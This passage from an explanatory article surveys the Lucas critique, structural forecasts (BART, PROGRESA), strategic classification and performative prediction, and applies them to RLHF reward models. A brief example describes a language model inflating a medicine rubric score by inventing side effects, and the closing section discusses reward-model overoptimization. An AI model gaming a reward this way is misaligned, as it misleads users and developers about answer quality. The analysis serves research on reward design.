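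A test of this kind reports a break about 5% of the time even when nothing has changed. In the forward-looking economies, where the equations had changed, the median rate was 6% and the highest was 15.8%. The fitted coefficients had moved very little, so these low rates were not simply due to the test being too weak to notice large changes. The coefficients moved little mainly because output did not respond much to interest rates. A one-point rise in the real interest rate directly lowered output by only about 0.09% in the next quarter. When Rudebusch roughly doubled this sensitivity, the test found the break in up to 45% of the simulations. He also warned that a model that held up through the historical changes might not suit rules outside that experience.

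So the size of the error depends on how strongly behavior responds to the rule. This makes the monetary evidence less reassuring when the rule is a reward function, because training is meant to make a model's behavior respond to the reward. Users and raters may respond more weakly, so the old relations might hold up better for them.

### Predictions for a new train and a new subsidy

A structural model is most useful when it can predict how people will respond to something they have never faced. The economist Daniel McFadden tried to do this in the 1970s with the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a new electric railway around San Francisco. As he recounted in the transport magazine Access (2002), his team surveyed travelers in 1972, surveyed a larger group in 1973, and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when BART was running.

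Planners at the time usually counted trips between zones of a city. McFadden modeled the choices of individual travelers. His model gives each way of traveling a value, V, based on features such as its cost, its waiting time and the walk to the stop. The probability that someone chooses option j is then

P(j) = e^V(j) / Σ e^V(k),

where the sum runs over all the options. With only two options, this is the same formula that reward models use for the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another.

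The formula can predict the share of an option that doesn't exist yet, provided that people will judge it by the same features. Suppose a car has a value of 1 and a bus a value of 0, which gives shares of 73% and 27%. If the features of a planned train give it a value of −0.5, the predicted shares are 63% for the car, 23% for the bus and 14% for the train. In this simple version, the train takes the same proportion of car users as of bus users, which would overstate bus use if trains mainly attract bus users.

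McFadden's forecast for journeys to work came out as follows:

| | Predicted share | Actual share in 1975 | Forecast minus actual, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

The official forecast for BART had been about 15%. McFadden's was far more accurate, but he conceded in Access Magazine that his team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons." They had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport and how much they would use the bus once BART was running. The almost perfect BART figure therefore exaggerates how well the model described travelers. The errors of 4.1 points for driving alone and 2.7 for the bus better indicate its accuracy.

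Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, had a stricter test available. In 1997 Mexico began a program, PROGRESA, that paid poor rural families if their children attended school regularly. To evaluate the program, Mexico randomly assigned 506 villages to receive the payments or serve as a control group. Together with some aid that did not depend on attendance, the payments came to about a quarter of average family income.

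Todd and Wolpin estimated their model from families who had never received the subsidy: those in the control villages, and those in the other villages before the payments began. The schools charged no tuition, so the data also contained no price differences that could show how a subsidy would work. But children who attend school give up wages they could have earned, and these wages varied.

In a simplified version of the model, a family sends its child to school if the value it places on schooling is greater than the wage it gives up. This value varies between families around an average α, with a spread σ. If w is the wage, b the subsidy and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, then

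probability of attending = 1 − Φ( (w − b − α) / σ ).

A subsidy has the same effect in this formula as an equal cut in the child's wage. If a child could earn 100 pesos and the subsidy is 30, school costs the family 70 pesos. The family should be as likely to choose school as a similar family with no subsidy whose child could earn 70. We can estimate α and σ from attendance at different wages, and these are enough to calculate the effect of any b.

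In the full model, parents decided each year whether to have another child, and whether each older child would study, work or stay at home. Todd and Wolpin found that the model's predictions closely matched the results of the experiment. They then used it to search for other payment schedules, and found one that it predicted would increase schooling more at a similar cost.

This method depends on finding something in the old data that people treat the same way as the new incentive. Parents might not treat a peso from the government like a peso from a child's work. Todd and Wolpin acknowledge that they could not allow for such a difference, because they used no data from after the program began. They also needed wages to vary for reasons unrelated to how much families valued schooling.

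Structural models don't always do better in such comparisons. Todd and Wolpin describe an earlier study of a firm that offered its older workers a bonus to retire. A structural model predicted the response better than a purely statistical one did. In another study, of young men's later occupations, the structural model did better for white-collar jobs and worse for blue-collar ones.

### Building a new rule from measured surprises

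McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, propose a way to predict the effects of a new rule without a detailed model of people's decisions. They use policy shocks, which are surprise departures from the existing rule, such as a central bank raising its interest rate by more than people expected. Economists already have methods for measuring what happens after such shocks.

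People may care about the path they expect interest rates to follow but not about why rates will follow it. If so, a lasting change of rule has the same effect as a set of surprises, all announced today, that produces the same expected path.

Suppose an oil shock raises inflation, and the central bank normally responds by raising its interest rate. We want to know what would happen if it held the rate constant instead. The figures below are invented and give changes in percentage points.

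| | Rate this year | Rate next year | Inflation this year | Inflation next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock under the old rule | +1.0 | +0.5 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Surprise one-point rise this year | +1.0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| One-point rise next year, announced now | 0 | +1.0 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

To cancel the central bank's response, we subtract one unit of the surprise rise and half a unit of the announced rise. The rate then stays constant in both years. Inflation becomes 2.0 + 0.4 + 0.15 = 2.55 points this year and 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.3 points next year.

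The 0.15 in this calculation arises because people change their behavior this year when they learn about next year's rate. An older method, which Sims and Zha proposed in 1995, keeps the rate constant with a new surprise each year. In the example, it would give 2.4 points for this year because people would still expect the old response next year. McKay and Wolf avoid this form of the Lucas critique by making all the announcements at the start.

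McKay and Wolf's proof depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the policy rule affects people only through the expected path of the interest rate, which fails if people also treat the central bank's decisions as a clue to something only the bank knows. The second is that effects are linear, so a surprise twice as large has twice the effect and a cut has the opposite effect to a rise. They therefore recommend the method for comparing responses to ordinary economic ups and downs, but not for a change in the inflation target.

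An exact answer also requires measured effects for surprises about every future period, and economists have measured only a few of these effects. McKay and Wolf therefore use the combination of available surprises that comes closest to the new rule. They applied this method to a shock to investment technology in the United States, using two published series of monetary surprises, one short-lived and the other more gradual. They could approximate several alternative rules well, including one that aimed at a steady path for total spending. They could not approximate a constant interest rate well, since the rate fell considerably even in the best approximation.

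A developer could use the same approach only if the log included deliberate small changes to the reward, which a log from one fixed reward does not. The assumption that effects scale linearly would also be a problem. In the medicine example, training lightly on the side-effect rubric could improve the answers by replacing As with Bs, while training harder would fill them with Cs. A developer who scaled up the measured effect of light training would predict a large improvement when quality would fall.

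## Strategic classification: predicting the response from a model of the agent

The economists who forecast train journeys and school attendance based their forecasts on what each option would cost people. Computer scientists apply the same idea to people facing an automated decision, such as whether to approve their loan, and call the subject strategic classification. A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes, here "accept" and "reject", by features such as income or test scores. People who know the rule may change their features to get accepted.

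*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects children partly by the number of books in their homes. In past data, this number is closely related to success at school. But parents who learn about the rule can cheaply fill an attic with unread books. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

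### A game with two moves

The model of Hardt and colleagues is a game. The designer moves first and publishes a classifier f, where f(x) is 1 if the rule accepts someone with features x and −1 if it rejects them. Each agent then chooses the new features y that maximize

f(y) − c(x, y),

where x stands for the agent's original features and c(x, y) for the cost of changing from x to y. This choice is the agent's best response. Acceptance raises f from −1 to 1, so a rejected agent will change if the cheapest way to get accepted costs less than 2. The designer wants to accept the agents whose original features merit it, and chooses f with their responses in mind.

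The main positive result covers separable costs. In the simplest case, every set of features has a score, and the cost of changing from one set to another is the increase in score, or zero if the new score is lower. An agent who wants to be accepted will then aim for the lowest-scoring features that the rule accepts. A complicated rule therefore works no better for the designer than a cut-off that accepts all features above a certain score. Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal cut-off from labeled examples. For each possible cut-off, it works out which logged agents would end up accepted and counts the mistakes. So if the designer knows the cost function, an ordinary log of unmanipulated features is enough to predict the result of a new rule.

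That condition is demanding because the designer has to know the cost function, all agents have to share it, and they have to respond exactly as it implies. (For a language model in training, the developer sets a comparable cost through the KL penalty.) *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are unrealistic, because for any two sets of features, changing from one to the other must cost nothing in at least one direction. This is plausible for the number of books someone owns, since people can give books away, but less plausible for occupations, since a nurse and an electrician would each have to retrain to do the other's job.

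Hardt and colleagues prove that without separable costs, even getting close to the best rule can be NP-hard, including when the designer knows the correct decision for every agent. Computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for NP-hard problems.

### Moving a cut-off from 0.7 to 0.9

Suppose test scores in a log are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a college wants to admit the 30% of applicants who score at least 0.7. The scores were logged when nothing depended on the test. Passing is now worth 1 to each applicant, and coaching that raises the score but not the applicant's ability costs 5 per unit of score. Applicants will therefore pay to raise their scores by up to 0.2, since 0.2 × 5 = 1.

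With a cut-off of 0.7, everyone who would have scored at least 0.5 now passes, which is 50% of applicants instead of 30%. If the college moves the cut-off to 0.9, only those who would have scored at least 0.7 will raise their scores enough to pass. The college then admits the 30% of applicants it wanted, although a plain backtest of the 0.9 cut-off would have predicted a pass rate of 10%.

The correction depends on the figure of 5, which the log doesn't contain. This is what happens if the college assumes 5 and the true cost is different:

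| True cost per unit | Largest rise worth paying for | Pass at 0.7 | Pass at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 70% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 50% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 40% | 20% |

If coaching costs half as much as the college assumed, the new cut-off admits 20 percentage points too many applicants, which is still better than the 40 points too many that the old one would have admitted. If coaching costs twice as much, the new cut-off admits 10 points too few and the old one would have admitted 10 points too many, so the adjustment hasn't reduced the size of the error. At a cost of 2.5, no cut-off would admit the right number if scores can't exceed 1, because 40% of applicants could reach a perfect score.

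Differences between applicants cause another kind of error. Suppose coaching costs 5 per unit for half of them and 10 for the other half. A cut-off of 0.85 would admit 35% of the first group and 25% of the second, which gives the intended 30% overall. But one in twelve of those admitted would have scored below 0.7 without coaching, and an equal number of applicants who would have scored above 0.7 without it would be rejected.

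Even a perfectly chosen cut-off burdens qualified applicants. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) discusses "social burden", the least effort that a qualified person needs to get accepted. With the cut-off at 0.9 and a cost of 5, two-thirds of the qualified applicants have to buy coaching. The average burden across all qualified applicants is a third of what passing is worth, up from zero with the old cut-off.

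Hardt and colleagues tested how much a wrong cost function matters, using 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They assigned rough costs to changing 15 features, with a high cost for removing a web link and a low cost for changing the number of words. They then calculated how spammers would respond if the true costs differed. Their classifier beat a standard one even when the assumed costs were considerably wrong and there was only a little gaming. The result is encouraging, but the responses were simulated and the spammers always found their best one.

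### Gaming and improvement

The college example assumed that coaching raises applicants' scores without changing their ability, which is called gaming. If applicants instead raise their scores by learning the subject, this is improvement, because it also changes the outcome the college cares about. The original cut-off of 0.7 would then pass 50% of applicants, all of whom would have the ability the college wanted. Raising it to 0.9 would shut out the 20% who would have studied enough to reach 0.7.

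Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, point out that methods designed only to prevent gaming can be too conservative in this way. To encourage improvement, a designer has to reward features that cause the outcome. Distinguishing these from features that are only correlated with it generally requires causal analysis.

A log of past behavior can't show by itself whether a feature causes the outcome it predicts. Children with many books at home may do better because they read the books, or because parents who buy books also help with homework. Both explanations could produce the same log, but only the first implies that children will benefit when their family buys books because of the admission rule. Distinguishing them requires giving books to randomly chosen families, finding a natural event that had a similar effect, or making an assumption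 about what causes what. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes work that uses changes in the published rule as the natural event. If a college starts giving more weight to a feature and applicants respond, their later results can show whether the feature affects performance. The methods it cites for doing this apply only to regression, where the rule predicts a number and not a class.

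The medicine rubric has the same problem, since a model can mention more side effects by adding true ones or by inventing them. In the log, answers that named side effects had an average true quality of 0.78, compared with 0.6 for answers that named none. This correlation comes mostly from answers with true lists, so it cannot be used to predict the quality of a list that a model lengthens to increase its reward.

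### Paying people to game a phone app

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field experiment in Nairobi that tested whether how hard each behavior is to change can be measured well enough to be useful. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that use phone activity to estimate whether they will repay, and some borrowers learn which habits increase their credit limit. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the researchers built an app that paid people according to what their phone use suggested about their income, intelligence or overall phone activity. The app recorded more than 1,000 features, and 1,557 people took part.

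In some weeks the app offered no payment, which showed how people normally used their phones. In other weeks it offered randomly chosen participants a payment for a single behavior, such as 12 Kenyan shillings for each incoming call. People sent about 25 more texts a week for each additional US cent paid per text, but an additional cent per person called during working hours led them to call only about 0.5 more people.

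The researchers turned these responses into costs by assuming that the cost of a change grows with its square. If changing a behavior by k units costs ½ck² and the rule pays b per unit, the best response is a change of

k = b / c.

For outgoing texts, they estimated c at 0.035. A standard rule for predicting income, fitted to the weeks without incentives, deducted 0.395 cents per outgoing text, because people with high incomes sent fewer. The model therefore predicts that a typical person who knew this rule would send about 11 fewer texts a week. The rule also added 0.625 cents per outgoing call, but c for calls was 0.591, so the model predicts only about one extra call a week.

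The adjusted rule anticipates these changes. Ordinary regression chooses a constant a and a weight b that minimize the average of (y − a − bx)², where y is the correct payment and x the normal behavior. The adjusted method minimizes the average of

(y − a − b(x + b/c))².

If c were the same for everyone, all scores would shift by the same amount and the constant could offset the change. But the researchers estimated that people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times easier than people at the 10th, so a high score might reflect high income or skill at gaming. The adjusted income rule cut the deduction for outgoing texts from 0.395 cents to 0.107 cents. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which were somewhat harder to manipulate.

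In the last part of the experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two rules. They showed some participants the exact formula and told others only what kind of person the app would reward. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in dollars per week for the income, intelligence and activity rules together. Payments averaged about $3.

| | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
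|---|---|---|
| Weeks without incentives | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Model's prediction if people know the formula | 4.34 | 3.85 |
| Actual result, formula shown | 4.93 | 4.31 |
| Actual result, formula hidden | 4.00 | 3.80 |

A backtest on the weeks without incentives would have slightly favored the standard rule, which then did clearly worse when people could see it. The model of costs predicted the right winner but underestimated both rules' errors. For income alone, however, it overestimated the standard rule's error, predicting $4.66 when the actual figure was $3.87. The adjusted rule's error was $3.66, so its advantage was about a quarter of the predicted one. The income figures come from only 91 weeks of individual data for the standard rule and 74 for the adjusted one.

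*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), a later version of the paper, reports that showing people the formula increased the standard rule's error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points) and the adjusted rule's error by 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points).

The 2020 paper also includes a simulation in which a backtest fails much more badly. The researchers chose a case where the most informative behavior was also the easiest to manipulate. On unmanipulated data, ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.27, compared with 9.2 for the adjusted rule. Once the simulated people responded, ordinary regression's error rose to 3,961, while the adjusted rule's fell to 1.9 with correct costs. When the researchers doubled the assumed costs and ignored links between behaviors, the adjusted rule's error was 10.8, still far below ordinary regression's.

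Randomized payments are expensive, so the researchers also tried cheaper ways to measure costs. They asked 177 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by these predictions were generally too low, but their correlation with the measured costs was 0.75. The 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* tests costs derived from hypothetical survey questions. According to the model, when people know the formula, an income rule based on these survey costs would have an error of $3.64, compared with $3.59 using experimentally measured costs and $3.88 with no adjustment. The survey costs did not improve predictions of intelligence. Surveys might therefore help a designer identify which features are easy to game, though nobody has tried these survey-based rules on real participants.

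### When the log contains only the final features

Björkegren and colleagues could observe people before any rule gave them a reason to change, but many logs begin after a rule is already in force. If the college had kept its cut-off at 0.7, its log would show 20% of applicants with a score of exactly 0.7, all of whom would have scored between 0.5 and 0.7 without coaching. If coaching cost everyone the same, the gap between 0.5 and 0.7 would show how much applicants were willing to raise their scores. But when costs differ, one applicant at 0.7 may have come from 0.4 with cheap coaching and another from 0.69 with expensive coaching. The log would show the same score for both, even though they would respond differently to a new cut-off.

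Vo, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure*, deal with this by changing how the log is made. Their main example is a bank that wants to estimate the profit from a new lending policy using records from the old one. Under the old policy, the bank proceeds as follows:

1. An applicant reports their original features, and the bank approves the loan with a probability that depends on them.
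2. A rejected applicant receives at least two recommended changes, such as paying off some debt, together with the chance of approval after each.
3. The applicant makes one of these changes or none. Those who make a change get a new decision.
4. The bank records the original features, the recommendations, the final features, the decisions and the profit.

The applicant reports the original features before the bank reveals anything about its policy, so these should be free of any adaptation. The model assumes that a change costs α × d. The bank knows the difficulty d, which is the same for everyone, but has to estimate the sensitivity α, which varies between people.

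An applicant's choice narrows the range of possible values for α. Suppose a rejected applicant has a 30% chance of approval without any change. A small change with a difficulty of 1 would raise it to 50%, and a large one with a difficulty of 3 would raise it to 70%. The applicant picks the option with the highest value among 0.3, 0.5 − α and 0.7 − 3α. Someone who makes the large change must have an α below 0.1, someone who makes the small change must have an α between 0.1 and 0.2, and someone who makes neither must have an α above 0.2.

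Vo and colleagues assume that α follows a log-normal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. The curve's center depends on the applicant's original features, but its width is the same for everyone. They fit the curve to all the observed ranges by maximum likelihood, picking the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable.

The bank can then predict choices under the new policy. If the chances of approval become 30%, 40% and 80%, nobody will make the small change, and people will make the large one if their α is below 0.167. Of those who previously made the small change, some will make the large one and others will make none. The bank could not have predicted this split from a log of final features alone.

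The last step is a doubly robust estimate that uses a model of profit as its predictor. Its importance weights compare how likely an applicant's whole path was under the two policies:

w = p_new(first decision, final features, final decision | original features) / p_old(the same).

As the log grows, the estimate approaches the true value if either the profit model is right or the old policy could have produced every path the new one might. In both cases, the distribution of α must also be right.

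The method's theory covers only features with a finite number of possible values, such as income brackets. It also assumes that applicants either make one of the recommended changes or keep their original features, and that profit depends only on the final features, the final decision and unrelated luck. Under this last assumption, every change is genuine, so a customer who pays off a debt to get a loan is as profitable as one who never had the debt. Hardt and colleagues assume the opposite, that only the original features matter. A bank would need causal evidence to know which assumption is closer to the truth.

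Vo and colleagues tested the estimator on simulated logs of 1,000 to 11,000 people, with 30 repetitions at each size. Its error shrank toward zero as the logs grew, even when the profit model was wrong or the old policy rarely produced some of the relevant paths. With the wrong parameters for α, the estimate converged to an incorrect value. They also added 1,000 people who sometimes ignored the recommendations and picked features at random. The resulting bias shrank in larger logs, but so did these people's share, because their number stayed at 1,000. The test doesn't show what would happen if their share stayed constant.

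Vo and colleagues also tested the estimator using data on German borrowers. From 1,000 real records, they generated 200,000 similar artificial ones, then simulated the applicants' choices and the bank's profit. The estimator again approached the correct value, but the version with wrong cost parameters did not. These results support the statistical method, but they do not show whether real borrowers would behave as the model predicts, because the simulated applicants followed the assumed model of choice.

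## Performative prediction: when each new model changes its own data

Strategic classification predicts how people will respond to a rule from how much money or effort each change would take them. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, drop this requirement and assume only that the data depend on the model in use, for whatever reason. They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely even if the customer never tries to game the model. A traffic app that predicts a clear road may send enough drivers there to block it.

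Their main tool is the distribution map, the function from a deployed model to the data that people then produce. If θ stands for a model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of the data once that model is in use. The model's performative risk is its average loss, or error, on those data:

PR(θ) = average of loss(z; θ) over data points z from D(θ).

A model is optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is stable if no other model would do better on the data that its deployment produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model back. A stable model may not be optimal, because a different model might produce data that are easier to predict.

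### A video site whose predictions partly come true

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which we can turn into an invented video site. The site offers tutorials and trailers. Its model predicts that a visitor will finish a tutorial with probability 1/2 + θ and a trailer with probability 1/2 − θ. The site displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which makes visitors more likely to finish them. The true probability for a tutorial is

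1/2 + μ + εθ,

and for a trailer it is 1/2 − μ − εθ. Let the base effect μ be 0.1 and the feedback ε be 0.2. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the visitor finishes and 0 otherwise.

The site starts with θ = 0, so it predicts a 50% completion rate for every video. Visitors finish 60% of tutorials, and retraining on these data gives θ = 0.1. The new predictions raise the completion rate to 62%, so the next round gives θ = 0.12, and the one after that gives 0.124. The sequence converges to the stable model, θ = μ / (1 − ε) = 0.125, where the predicted and actual completion rates for tutorials are both 62.5%.

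The optimal model is at μ / (1 − 2ε), or about 0.167. It predicts a 66.7% completion rate for tutorials when the true rate is 63.3%. The exaggeration makes the predictions less accurate, but it also pushes completion rates further from 50%, which makes outcomes easier to predict and lowers the loss overall.

A backtest on the original log measures each new model's loss on data that the old model caused:

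| θ | Backtest on the log from θ = 0 | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 0.1 | 0.2400 | 0.2360 |
| 0.125 (stable) | 0.2406 | 0.2344 |
| 0.167 (optimal) | 0.2444 | 0.2333 |

The backtest ranks the three new models in exactly the wrong order. It also can't show which of them is stable, because a model's stability depends on data that only its own deployment would produce.

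Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, point out that stability is easy to check after deployment by collecting fresh data, fitting the best model to them, and seeing whether it beats the one in use. No such check exists for optimality. If the site deployed the stable model and kept a new log, 0.125 would come out best in every backtest on that log. The survey compares stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

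The mistake matters little in this example, because the stable model achieves 94% of the possible reduction in loss. With feedback of 0.35 instead of 0.2, the stable model would be at 0.154 and the optimal one at 0.333, and the gap between their losses would grow from 0.001 to almost 0.01.

### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

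- The loss is smooth, which means that a small change in the data or the model changes the slope of the loss only slightly. Without this, a tiny shift in the data could move the best model a long way.
- The loss is strongly convex, so it curves upward at least as much as some fixed parabola and has one clear lowest point.
- The data are not too sensitive to the model. If the parameters change by one unit, the data move by at most ε, measured as the average distance one would have to shift the data points to turn the old distribution into the new one.

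If γ is the minimum curvature and L the limit on how fast the slope can change, the third condition requires ε < γ / L. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εL / γ. In the video example, the distance shrinks to a fifth of its previous value each round, from 0.125 to 0.025, 0.005 and 0.001.

Retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is not met. Perdomo and colleagues show why curvature matters with a loss of y × θ, which is a straight line in θ, where θ ranges from −1 to 1. The data respond weakly to the model, with y = εθ for a small positive ε. When θ is 1, y is slightly positive, so retraining picks −1, where the loss is lowest. Now y is slightly negative, so retraining picks 1 again. Retraining alternates between the two forever, however weak the feedback is, because a sloped straight line is always lowest at one end.

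In another of their examples, a small change in the prediction can abruptly change the data. Suppose every driver takes a certain road if an app puts the road's chance of congestion below one half, and no driver takes it otherwise. If the app predicts 0, the road jams. After retraining, the app predicts 1, and the road is empty. Retraining alternates between these two predictions, both of which are completely wrong, and no stable prediction exists. The optimal prediction is one half, which has a squared error of 0.25, compared with 1 for each of the other two.

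Even when retraining converges, the result may be poor. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Kε / γ, where K is how fast the loss can change as the data change, ε is the strength of the feedback, and γ is the curvature of the loss. The bound is therefore small when the feedback is weak and the loss strongly curved. Zhao (2022) notes in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* that without such conditions the two models can be arbitrarily far apart.

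### Regularized retraining

*The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) identifies a simple case in which plain retraining produces a suboptimal model. The model predicts a number and is trained with squared loss. The stable model, the one retraining settles on, is optimal if the prediction shifts only the average of the data, but not if it also changes the spread. The video site has this problem because moving a completion rate away from 50% also makes the outcome less variable.

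Suppose a shop forecasts daily sales of a product and gives it more shelf space when the forecast is high. With a forecast of θ, sales have a mean of 10 + 0.5θ and a standard deviation of 1 + 0.25θ. Retraining settles at a forecast of 20, which is correct on average, but sales vary so much that the mean squared error is 36. The optimal forecast is 15.2. Sales then average 17.6, so the forecast is too low by 2.4, but sales vary less and the mean squared error is 28.8. Kabra and Patel's formula gives the stable model's extra loss, as a share of the optimal loss, as the square of 0.25 / (1 − 0.5), or 25%.

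Regularization can fix this by adding a penalty on large forecasts to the loss at each retraining. With the right penalty, 0.158 times the squared forecast in this example, retraining settles at 15.2. But calculating that penalty requires knowing how both the average and the spread respond to the forecast, and a log from a single forecast doesn't contain that information. A penalty of 0.5 would lower the forecast to 10 and raise the error to 37.25, slightly worse than with no penalty.

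Kabra and Patel also show that a model retrained on a fixed number of new data points each round never fully settles, because every round adds sampling noise. The model does settle if the number of new points grows each round, or if training includes a steadily growing penalty on departures from the previous model.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, extends the case for regularization to strong feedback. He assumes that an outcome such as watch time is the sum of an item's intrinsic quality and b times the model's current prediction. If b is 3, unregularized predictions roughly triple each round. With a penalty δ on squared predictions, the update becomes

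next prediction = (quality + b × current prediction) / (1 + δ),

which converges whenever 1 + δ is larger than b. With a δ of 6, predictions settle at a quarter of each item's quality. They are wrong in absolute terms but rank the items correctly.

The ranking is reliable only if the feedback is equally strong for every item. Suppose one item has a quality of 1 and no feedback, while another has a quality of 0.8 and feedback of 0.5. Without a penalty, their predictions settle at 1 and 1.6, so the worse item ranks first.

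Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that learn partly from text by earlier models. If each round's training data are 10% fresh human text and 90% output from the latest model, the model's distance from the human distribution shrinks by 10% per round and falls to a tenth after 22 rounds. If developers instead keep all earlier data and add new text in the same proportions, the distance shrinks far more slowly, and halving it eventually requires multiplying the total number of rounds by about 1,000. With no fresh text, the model does not change.

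These results assume unlimited data, a perfect fit in every round, and synthetic text that is an ordinary sample of the model's output. In RLHF, training shifts the output toward whatever the reward model scores highly, so a steady supply of fresh human judgments doesn't guarantee the same stability.

### Learning how the data respond

Finding an optimal model requires some knowledge of the distribution map. You can get it by making small random changes to the deployed model and seeing which ones lower the loss. If the video site is at the stable point of θ = 0.125, it can show some visitors predictions based on 0.115 and others predictions based on 0.135. The average losses will be 0.2349 and 0.2339, so the site should increase θ. Retraining alone would leave it at 0.125.

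This approach requires a lot of traffic. Loss varies from visitor to visitor by so much more than 0.001 that the site would need nearly 120,000 visitors per version before the difference reached twice its standard error. A model with many parameters also has many possible directions to test. Small steps can lead to a poor local solution, because performative risk may have several low points or, as Perdomo and colleagues show, even curve downward when all three conditions for retraining hold.

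Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a more economical search by Jagadeesan and co-authors, which puts a margin of error around a backtest. After deploying one model, a developer can calculate any other model's loss on the resulting data. That model's performative risk will differ from this figure by at most

K × ε × distance between the two models' parameters.

The developer can then rule out any model whose best possible result is worse than another's worst possible result. The formula also implies that a backtest is reliable when the new model is close to the old one or the data barely respond to the change. In the video example, the backtest of the optimal model is off by 0.011 on the log from θ = 0, but only by 0.003 on a log from θ = 0.125. However, the developer has to know K and ε, and Zhao objects that such a search has to explore the whole parameter space, which is often infeasible.

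Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, instead fit a model of the response:

1. Deploy a varied set of models and record the data that each one causes.
2. Choose a formula for how the data depend on the model, and estimate its unknown numbers.
3. Calculate which model would be best if the formula were right. This step needs no further data.

At the video site, deploying θ = 0 and θ = 0.1 gives completion rates of 60% and 62% for tutorials. If the relation is a straight line, the base effect is 0.1 and the feedback is 0.2, so the site can calculate the optimum of 0.167 without having tried it. A log from one model would not be enough, because a completion rate of 62.5% at θ = 0.125 would fit both these effects and a base effect of 0.125 with no feedback. The hiring-subsidy example has the same ambiguity, since one policy rule revealed only the product of two unknowns.

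An ordinary history of retraining may supply the missing variation. Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to estimate the feedback if it is constant. The site's parameters went from 0 to 0.1 to 0.12, so the ratio of the second change to the first is 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2. If visitors' tastes also changed between rounds, the ratio would reflect both that change and the feedback.

### When the response model is wrong

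A wrong formula can make the result worse than plain retraining. Suppose the video site runs out of prominent places to show videos, so that raising θ above 0.1 has no further effect on visitors. The data from 0 and 0.1 would be the same as before, so the straight-line model still gives 0.167 as the best θ. Its predicted loss there is 0.2333, but the actual loss would be 0.2378. Plain retraining would settle at 0.12, which is optimal in this case, with a loss of 0.2356. A trial at 0.2 would reveal the mistake, but more visitors at 0 and 0.1 would not, because the effect is unchanged in that range.

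Lin and Zrnic prove that the chosen model's performative risk exceeds the optimum by at most

2 × (misspecification error + statistical error).

The misspecification error is the largest gap, across all models, between a model's real performative risk and the risk the formula would predict with unlimited data. It doesn't shrink as the log grows. The statistical error falls roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as much data. By comparison, the guaranteed error of a search method that assumes no formula falls so slowly that halving it for a model with ten parameters takes about 2,000 times as much data. An imperfect formula can therefore be the better choice for any realistic amount of data.

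Their simulations support this. In one, the data responded to the model along a curve, while the formula used a straight line. In another, simulated people faced costs that grew with the 2.5th or third power of a change, while the formula used the square. In both cases the method quickly reached a loss somewhat above the optimum and stayed there. With the correct formula, the excess went to zero. Methods without a formula improved slowly, and plain retraining soon stopped at a suboptimal model.

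Almost all the evidence in this field comes from simulations of this kind. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) write in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that they know of no real dataset that records how people responded to a range of deployed models. Collecting such data is expensive, and in some settings it could be unethical. It can also be slow, because although traffic may adjust to a new app within hours, loan applicants may take years to work out what a bank rewards. Kehrenberg and colleagues also describe guarding against a wrong formula by choosing the model with the best worst-case performance across all distribution maps close to the fitted one.

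### Reward models that change the policy they judge

Wolf and colleagues point out that iterated RLHF, the repeated retraining of both reward model and policy, fits this framework. The reward model is the predictor, and the distribution map takes a reward model to the outputs of a policy trained on it. A reward model is stable if training on preferences collected on those outputs would produce the same reward model.

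A developer who trains the reward model only once is in the same position as the video site after its first retraining. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model that can't match human judgment exactly is the best approximation only for the outputs it learned from, so once the policy's outputs move away from those, training may miss the best policy even with unlimited preference data. On this account, the shift in outputs causes overoptimization.

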